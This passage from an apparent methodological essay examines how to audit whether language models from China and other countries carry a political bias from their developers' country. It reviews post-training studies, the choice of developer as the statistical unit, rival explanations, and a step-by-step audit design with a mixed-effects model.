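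The researchers read the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B as its next word, and calculated log P(A) − log P(B). They expressed this as favourability to China and averaged it over both orders of the countries, which cancels any preference for one letter. A score of 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

The main results use only the 31 scenarios in which answers usually changed between the "more justified" and "less justified" questions, a selection the researchers call the coherence filter. The effects went in the same direction with a looser threshold that kept 75 scenarios and a stricter one that kept 18. The researchers dropped an early DeepSeek model because its answers to the two opposite questions tended to point to the same country. This audit therefore doesn't cover DeepSeek, the Chinese company that appears in most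 others.

The table shows favourability to China with English prompts. The ranges for Llama and Gemma follow from the study's summary statistics.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (China) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (China) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (China) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (China) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Mistral (France) | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |
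| Llama 3 (US) | −0.2 to −0.3 | −0.96 | −0.7 to −0.8 |
| Gemma 4 (US) | −0.2 to −0.3 | −1.01 | −0.7 to −0.8 |

Qwen is by far the clearest case. Its odds of siding with China rose from 0.86 to about 18 after post-training, a factor of 21. Only the post-trained models' prompts included a sentence acknowledging that both sides had a point, but the shift stayed above 3 when both versions' prompts included it or neither did. Telling Qwen to be neutral reduced its score on the "more justified" question from 3.09 to 1.37 without removing the leaning. Even with invented countries, it favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and the English-sounding Bretherland least, so it wasn't just repeating facts about real states.

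However, the size of Qwen's bias depends heavily on how it answers. When it wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its score fell to 0.84, or odds of 2.3 to 1. Its final choices favoured China only slightly more than half the time, because it usually picked option B whichever country that was.

### How strong is the pattern across companies?

Six of the seven models shifted towards what Bladon and Bent count as the developer's side. If each model were equally likely to shift either way, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 0.125, so this sign test can't rule out chance. A t-test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but Qwen and Mistral contribute more than half of the total shift.

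"The developer's side" is also defined differently for the two groups. Chinese models count as loyal if they move towards China, and Western models if they move away from it. The count therefore tests for a division between China and the West rather than for loyalty to the home country. In English, Mistral's post-trained model leans against France, its own country (−1.46).

Mistral did favour France when prompted in French, with a score of +0.45, but a check on the answer format casts doubt on whether this shows a home-country bias that appears only in the home language. The researchers added the probabilities of A and B to see whether each model was really answering with a letter. The total was at least 0.97 for most models, but for Mistral it was 0.09 in English and 0.60 in French.

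A score of −1.46 in English could thus mean a probability of 0.017 for France and 0.073 for the other country, with the remaining 0.91 on words that the score ignores. Part of the change between English and French may come from Mistral being more likely to answer with a letter in French. For its base model in English, the two answers had a combined probability of just 0.0004, so the −0.73 in the table is very unreliable. Mistral is also the only French model in the panel.

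The first character of an answer can change the direction of a model's measured shift. GLM's post-trained model always began with a line break, so the answer letters had almost no probability at that point. Yi often began with an opening bracket. The researchers supplied these characters themselves and read the probabilities that followed. This correction changed Yi's score from −0.22, which would have been a shift towards China, to −0.72, a shift away. With Yi's uncorrected score, all seven models would have moved towards the developer's side, and the sign test would have given p = 0.016.

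Yi is the only counterexample, and its shift is small, but it shows that post-training by a Chinese company doesn't always make a model more favourable to China. GLM's base model, unlike the other six, had strong preferences between countries, and post-training reduced them. Bladon and Bent suspect that the published "base" model had already been trained on assistant-style data. If so, GLM's shift of +1.36 doesn't measure the full effect of post-training.

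Without Mistral and GLM, whose base scores are unreliable, four of the five remaining models shifted towards the developer's side, and the t-test gives p of about 0.17. There is strong evidence that post-training moved Qwen, but only weak evidence for a general rule across companies.

### What a neutral base model can hide

Qwen's base model put 99.8 per cent of its probability on the two answer letters and still showed no clear preference, so its neutral score isn't due to a failure to answer. But a base model continues documents, whatever their point of view. Its training text may include Chinese newspapers that blame the United States for an incident and American ones that blame China. A multiple-choice question doesn't indicate which kind of document to continue, so the two tendencies could cancel out.

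Post-training might then make one of these voices the default. The assistant would appear biased and the base model neutral, although both leanings came from the training text. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell whether post-training installs a bias or makes an existing one measurable. An auditor could look for hidden leanings by prompting the base model with the openings of a news report, an encyclopaedia entry and a forum post about the same dispute.

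Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found political positions in base models. They studied three models with public training data, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used AI classifiers to label the stance of sampled documents on eight issues such as migration and welfare. They then gave the models 239 policy statements, each in 72 versions, and repeated each version 30 times. The stances in the training text and in the models' answers correlated at 0.88, and the correlation was already present in most of the base models.

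The link also persisted after post-training, but that doesn't show which stage produced it, because the data for both stages leaned left in OLMo 3, the only model whose post-training data the researchers could examine. Its main pre-training text had 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the sample dialogues used in post-training had 6.3. The data were also mostly English and the issues domestic, so the study provides little evidence about China. It does weaken the general claim that base models are politically neutral.

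### Do the two studies conflict?

Waight and colleagues varied the training text and kept post-training the same, while Bladon and Bent did the reverse. Both found an effect of what they varied, and the two findings are compatible. Waight and colleagues asked about leaders and institutions, topics on which state media make up an unusually large share of Chinese text. Bladon and Bent instead used invented disputes in which any two countries could swap roles, so they could not ask about Taiwan, Tiananmen or Xinjiang.

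Bladon and Bent's figures give some support to the idea that the imprint enters through training text. All seven base models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81 log-odds and by 0.32 on average. If language had no effect, all seven would be unlikely to shift in the same direction (p = 0.016). Without Mistral and GLM, the average falls to 0.17 and p rises to 0.06. After post-training, the average shift was 0.52, but it varied so much between models that the increase could easily be chance (p = 0.66). Language therefore seems to have a small effect before post-training, though the Xinhua-style wording of the Chinese scenarios may have contributed.

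Other figures suggest that, on disputes of this kind, a larger share of Chinese training text made little difference on its own. Qwen's base model was trained mainly on Chinese text, according to Bladon and Bent, but its favourability towards China differed from that of Llama's base model by only about 0.1 in English and slightly more in Chinese. The base models of Baichuan and Yi were no more favourable to China than Llama's.

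The studies conflict if each is read as a complete explanation, but neither study's results require that reading. Most of the evidence from Waight and colleagues concerns how American models change with language, so post-training could still account for the whole difference between Chinese and American models. Given Bladon and Bent's results, state media could still affect every developer's answers in Chinese, and post-training could select among leanings already in the training text.

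*It's the Humans, Not the Data* also leaves open whether any developer intended the result. Companies don't disclose enough to show which step of post-training caused the shift, and training a model to be helpful or cautious could change how it evaluates countries as a side effect. The paper's title draws too sharp a contrast, because sample dialogues and ratings are training data too.

The two routes can also work together in models from non-Chinese developers. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article for *Fortune*, describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board of ten models, most of them American. The models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism of targets in countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China or Thailand, and 14 per cent for targets in freer countries. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia,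 its reasoning nearly always cited criminal law or bans on insulting the monarch.

A model can learn about such laws only from text, but its caution about breaking them probably comes from post-training. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so this caution isn't inevitable. An auditor who finds that post-training makes a model reluctant to criticise Xi Jinping therefore can't assume the Chinese state was involved.

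### An experiment that would separate the routes

Researchers could settle much of this by varying the text and the post-training in the same experiment. They would train two base models from scratch on the same data, except that one would get state media and the other unscripted Chinese text on similar subjects. They would then post-train one copy of each model on neutral answers and another on answers that follow official positions. The table gives invented shares of favourable answers to questions asked in Chinese about China's government.

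| | Neutral post-training | Official post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Without state media | 20% | 50% |
| With state media | 30% | 55% |

In this example, state media add 10 points after neutral post-training and 5 points after official post-training. Replacing neutral post-training with official post-training adds 30 points without state media and 25 with them. Both routes matter, but post-training has the larger effect and partly hides the effect of the text. If neutral post-training erased the text's effect, the two figures in the first column would be equal. Asking the same questions in English and Spanish would show whether each effect appears only in Chinese.

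The researchers should also test the base models and save copies throughout training, as OLMo's developers do. They would need a method that works equally well before and after post-training, such as comparing the probabilities a model gives to a favourable and an unfavourable sentence of similar length in the same article.

Cost is the main obstacle. Waight and colleagues considered it too expensive to train many models from scratch. Smaller models would be cheaper, but Bladon and Bent found that models with under a billion weights chose the same letter every time.

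A version requiring less training would start from existing base models. Arbabi and Kerschbaum in effect tried half of this when they shifted an American model's answers on China by training it on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The other half would be to give Chinese and American base models identical post-training in both Chinese and English. If the Chinese models still gave more favourable answers about China in English, the difference would have to come from something before post-training, most likely the text their developers chose. If the gap disappeared, post-training would be the better explanation, unless the new training had only hidden a difference between the base models.

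## From a difference between models to a claim about a country

A claim about Chinese models in general also covers models from Chinese developers that the auditor didn't test. To support it, the auditor has to test models from several Chinese developers and measure how much they differ.

### Why the developer is the unit

Suppose auditors score models from 0 to 100 on how favourable they are to the Chinese government. They test D developers per country, V versions from each developer and N answers from each version. The gap between the two countries' averages then has a standard error of

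SE = √[2 × (σ²_developer / D + σ²_version / (D × V) + σ²_answer / (D × V × N))]

The table assumes standard deviations of 10 points between developers in one country, 5 between versions from one developer and 50 between single answers.

| Developers per country | Versions each | Answers per version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 100,000 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,000 | 7.3 |
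| 8 | 1 | 1,000 | 5.6 |

Asking a hundred times as many questions hardly helps, because every answer from a company's model reflects the same company's decisions.

An auditor can also test the gap by shuffling the country labels, which requires no assumption about how scores are distributed. If origin made no difference, every way of assigning the labels would be equally likely to produce the largest gap. With three Chinese and three American developers, there are 20 ways to assign the labels. Even if all three Chinese developers score above all three American ones, swapping the labels produces an equally large gap in the opposite direction. The two-sided p-value therefore can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10, however many questions the auditor asks. With four developers from each country, there are 70 ways to assign the labels, and the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

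Many audits can't reach even that. Huang, Lin and colleagues compared one Chinese model with one American model, so shuffling always gives p = 1. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) examines the effect of national origin using models from two Chinese and two Western developers, so the lowest possible p is 2/6, or 0.33. Liu and colleagues shuffled labels among four Chinese and four American models, but two of the American models came from OpenAI. Counting developers instead of models leaves four Chinese and three American, so the lowest possible p is 2/35, or 0.057.

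*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* shows how much the choice of unit matters. It measures state-aligned framing in image-reading models, meaning answers that advance the Chinese government's account of a subject. Across 21,708 answers, a regression gave p < 10⁻⁴⁶ for the effect of origin. The regression accounted for many answers sharing an image, so its p-value shows that the gap would probably recur with other images, but not that it would recur with other developers. The panel had seven Chinese models and two others, so the smallest possible p-value with models as the unit is 2/36, or 0.056. Four of the seven are successive Alibaba models, which leaves four Chinese developers against two and raises the smallest possible p-value to 2/15, or 0.13.

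Counting Alibaba four times also enlarges the gap. Its four models used state-aligned framing in 4.8, 7.2, 21.4 and 33.0 per cent of answers, an average of 16.6, while the other three Chinese models averaged about 7.9. If each developer counts once, the Chinese average falls from 12.9 to 10.1 per cent, and the gap with the two non-Chinese models falls from 8.9 to 6.1 points.

Different model names don't guarantee different models either. The eight Russian models in Didenko and colleagues' panel came from only four companies, and two of them, Yandex's Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical answers. The choice of unit matters for questions too. After correction for multiple tests, 11 of 22 differences between English and Russian were significant when the researchers treated every response as independent, but none were when they treated each scenario as one observation.

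An auditor who has tested every major Chinese developer can fairly say that "the Chinese models on sale this year are more favourable to their government", because that description doesn't require generalising to other developers. But attributing the difference to Chinese origin implies that another company working under the same conditions would probably show it too. The best evidence on whether it would is how much the existing companies differ from one another.

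In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) used a panel much better suited to this purpose, with 12 models from seven American developers and 12 from nine Chinese ones, similar in average capability. They asked the models for help gaining power or taking it from someone else, for example by getting a promotion that would displace a superior. They also included control requests that models often refuse but that shift no power.

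The Chinese models' odds of refusing the power-related requests were 2.32 times those of the American models. This difference was not significant (p = 0.067), despite 13,824 answers, because the analysis treated the models as a sample from a wider population. The p-value implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.9 to 5.7, which includes both no difference and a very large one.

The gap between countries was wider on power-related requests than on the controls, by a factor of 1.93 in the odds (p = 0.017). This suggests that general caution can't explain the whole gap. However, the analysis had a term for each model but none for each developer. If models from one company resemble one another, both p-values are too low.

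Martorell and colleagues also weighted some results by how much people use each model, which gave a single OpenAI model 40 per cent of the weight. Usage weights suit a claim about what users encounter, but each developer should count equally in a claim about a country's developers.

### Rival explanations and how to test them

Even a gap that holds across many developers may have a cause other than national laws, media or institutions.

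| Rival explanation | Design that tests it |
|---|---|
| Models from one country are larger, newer or more capable | Match models on size, release date and capability |
| A filter in the hosted service blocks the answers | Compare downloaded weights with the hosted service |
| Developers trained on another model's outputs | Compare base versions as well as finished assistants |
| Developers serve different markets | Compare developers within one country |

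In the study of image-reading models, both models from outside China came out in September 2024, but five of the seven Chinese models came out in 2025 or later. Alibaba's model from August 2024 had a rate of 4.8 per cent, close to the 4.0 per cent average for the two non-Chinese models. Much of the gap between the Chinese and non-Chinese models could therefore reflect changes over time that newer American and French models might share.

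Evidence on whether a model's size affects its political positions is mixed. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites a finding by Peng and colleagues that neither size nor openness predicts a model's positions, whereas *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* found that larger models leaned further towards the libertarian left. Comparing models of similar size is therefore safer than assuming that size doesn't matter.

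Auditors shouldn't match models on everything, though. If Chinese law leads developers to filter their training text, comparing only models trained on similar text would remove part of the imprint auditors are looking for.

Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the provider's content review as refusals, so their refusal figure for Alibaba's hosted Qwen model may reflect both a filter and the model's weights. If the weights are public, an auditor can separate the two effects by testing the weights directly, as Naseh and colleagues did with DeepSeek-R1.

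If two countries' base models differ but their assistants don't, distillation may have hidden an imprint. The comparison isn't conclusive, because some developers also train their base models on text written by other models.

The intended market is harder to isolate. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek passed five in Chinese but only one in English, Qwen passed three and two, and Kimi two and one. Ko suggests that developers deliberately promote Beijing's position to foreign readers. But Qwen's and Kimi's results differ by only one question each, and DeepSeek's could have other causes, such as different post-training data in the two languages. An auditor could test Ko's explanation by comparing models from Chinese companies that sell mainly at home with models from those that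 sell mainly abroad. If the intended market explains the results, the second group should be more favourable to Beijing in English.

### A worked control with sensitive and harmless images

Control topics show whether a gap is specific to the subjects a state cares about. For the August 2026 study of image-reading models, two coders classed 155 of 200 photographs as sensitive and 45 as harmless. The sensitive photographs showed subjects with a record of censorship or state suppression, such as the man who stood in front of the tanks in Beijing in 1989. The harmless ones included the standard portrait of Mao. The table gives the share of answers with state-aligned framing.

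| | Sensitive images | Harmless images |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 18.38% | 3.54% |
| Other models | 5.92% | 0.37% |
| Gap in points | 12.46 | 3.17 |

If Chinese models described everything about China flatteringly, the gap should also appear with harmless images. Subtracting the gap for harmless images from the gap for sensitive ones leaves 9.29 points that a general tendency to flatter China doesn't explain.

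This conclusion assumes that a general difference would add the same number of points to both kinds of image, but it might multiply the rates instead. Suppose Chinese models were three times as likely as the others to use this framing, whatever the subject. Their rates would be 17.8 per cent on sensitive images and 1.1 per cent on harmless ones. Subtracting the gap on harmless images from the gap on sensitive ones would then leave 11 points, even though the ratio between the models didn't depend on the subject. The actual ratio was higher for harmless images (9.6) than for sensitive ones (3.1), but the figure for harmless images is very uncertain because the judge flagged only two of the non-Chinese models' 540 answers about them.

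The subtraction also assumes that both groups recognise the sensitive subjects equally well. A model that recognises a man and some tanks but not the event shown cannot reframe that event. When prompted in Chinese, the non-Chinese models left out or misstated expected facts in 92 per cent of answers and the Chinese models in 84 per cent, so differences in recognition may account for part of the gap.

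The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, probably exaggerated the gap between the Chinese and non-Chinese models. In a sample, it missed all six cases of state-aligned framing that most human raters saw in the non-Chinese models' answers, but it missed only 17 of 35 in the Chinese models' answers. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the remaining difference was 4.70 points and not statistically significant.

The choice of controls could have the opposite effect. Of the 45 harmless images, 34 showed Hong Kong, Taiwan, Chinese leaders or Party symbols. If an imprint also affects answers about these subjects, the subtraction removes some of the imprint from the result.

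Only two of the nine models, Mistral's Pixtral and Meta's Llama 3.2, came from outside China. The study reports p = 0.008 for the difference between the two gaps, but a permutation test comparing seven models with two can't produce a p-value below 0.056 for this measure either. The evidence is therefore suggestive for these nine models and weak for Chinese developers in general.

### One full audit, step by step

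An audit of Chinese and American models could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the constructs. General support for state authority is one, and agreement with a particular government's positions is another. Fix the comparisons and exclusion rules before collecting any answers.
2. Write 40 items on general authority and 40 on sensitive subjects, naming the country wherever it matters. Make half of each set reverse-keyed. Include the American government's positions as well as the Chinese government's, and score them separately.
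3. Write 40 control items of the same form about harmless subjects, for example the government's record on railways instead of its record in Xinjiang. Use a pilot study to find controls on which models from third countries are about as favourable as on the sensitive items. This keeps the rates away from zero, so that differences and ratios are more likely to agree.
4. Prepare every item in English, Chinese and a neutral third language such as Spanish. Use team translation, and check the pilot answers for items that shift unusually far between languages.
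5. Give each item three rating-scale wordings and two writing tasks. Present each rating question with its options in both orders, and ask every prompt twice in fresh conversations.
6. Recruit eight developers per country and test two versions from each, matched across countries on size, release date and capability. Finding enough American developers may be difficult, since the *PowerBench* panel had only seven. Add several developers from third countries to show which group is unusual.
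7. Use downloaded weights where they exist. Test a subset again through the hosted service, and test the base versions with a method that suits them.
8. Code refusals, deflections and official framing separately, check the codes against a blind human sample, and report bounds for the missing answers.
9. Correct the ratings for response style, then average each model's results over wordings, option orders and repeats. Analyse ratings and written texts separately.

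This plan requires 5,760 answers per model and about 184,000 for 32 models. Martorell and colleagues collected 495,936, so the scale is feasible.

The auditor can then fit a mixed model, a regression that estimates average effects and also lets developers, versions and items vary around them. For the sensitive and control items about China, in one language and one answer format, it is

y_mi = β₀ + β₁O_d + β₂S_i + β₃O_dS_i + a_d + b_dS_i + v_m + h_mS_i + w_i + c_iO_d + ε_mi

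Here y_mi is how favourable model m is to the Chinese government on item i, from 0 to 100. O_d is ½ for a Chinese developer and −½ for an American one, and S_i is 1 for a sensitive item and 0 for a control. β₁ is therefore the gap between countries on control topics, and β₃ is the additional gap on sensitive topics.

The term a_d lets each developer differ from its country's average on control topics, and b_d lets it differ in how much sensitive topics change its answers. Developers are "nested" in origin because each belongs to only one country. The terms v_m and h_m do the same for versions within a developer. The term w_i lets items differ in how favourable the answers are, and c_i lets the gap between countries vary from item to item. The remaining error is ε_mi. Without a_d and b_d, the software would treat each version as independent evidence about the country, and the p-value would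 usually be far too small.

Even with these terms, a small panel gives only an imprecise estimate of the variation between developers. Didenko and colleagues cite advice to have about 50 independent units, and warn that with 11 to 20 models a nominal 5 per cent test gives false alarms 8 to 12 per cent of the time. The auditor should therefore also average the sensitive-minus-control difference for each developer and then shuffle the country labels. Leaving out one developer at a time shows whether a single company produces the result.

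An imprint of official positions would appear as a β₃ that remains clear in at least one language after the checks on matched models, filters and base versions. A general difference in values would appear as a gap on the authority items. Those items have no separate controls, so a claim based on that gap needs even more support from the same checks.

A non-significant β₃ does not show that there is no imprint. The auditor can conclude that any additional gap on sensitive topics is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, such as ten points, only if the 90 per cent interval for β₃ lies entirely within that margin in all three languages, and the conclusion holds only for this construct. An interval that includes zero but extends beyond the margin is inconclusive. Liu and colleagues used a ten-point margin in a similar way to show that Chinese models treated requests about foreign democracies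 and invented places about equally.

This standard is hard to meet. Given the standard errors in the first table, the 90 per cent interval extends about 15.5 points either side of the estimate with four developers per country and about 10 points with eight. Four developers would therefore be too few to rule out a ten-point imprint, and eight would be enough only if the measured gap were almost exactly zero.

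### Countries with one or two developers

If Mistral is the only French developer in a panel, O_d and a_d describe the same company, so no statistical method can separate the influence of France from Mistral's own choices. The auditor should report the result as a finding about Mistral. Bladon and Bent, whose sign test counted each developer once, did something similar when they called Mistral's shift towards France under French prompts an "existence proof".

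Adding foreign developers allows only a limited test. If Mistral scores higher than all n other developers, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 / (n + 1), so the auditor would need 39 others to reach 0.05. Even then, the result would show only that Mistral is unusual, not French models in general. With two French developers, eight others are enough for a p-value of 2/45, or 0.044, but only if the French developers rank in the top two or bottom two.

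Pooling French developers with others in the European Union makes the group larger, but the claim is then about the European Union, not France. Questions that swap only the country's name can show whether Mistral's answers about France differ from its answers about a similar country. Putting the same questions to non-French models would show whether that difference is specific to Mistral, but not whether French conditions caused it.

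An auditor could also use a change in the law. Russia's requirements for "sovereign" and "national" models are due to apply from March 2027. The auditor could test each Russian developer's models before and after that date, along with foreign models released in the same months. If only the Russian models moved towards official positions, and only on subjects the law covers, the law would be a more plausible cause than a general trend in the industry. Because there are few developers, the auditor would still have to check whether each company had changed its base model or training methods at the same time.
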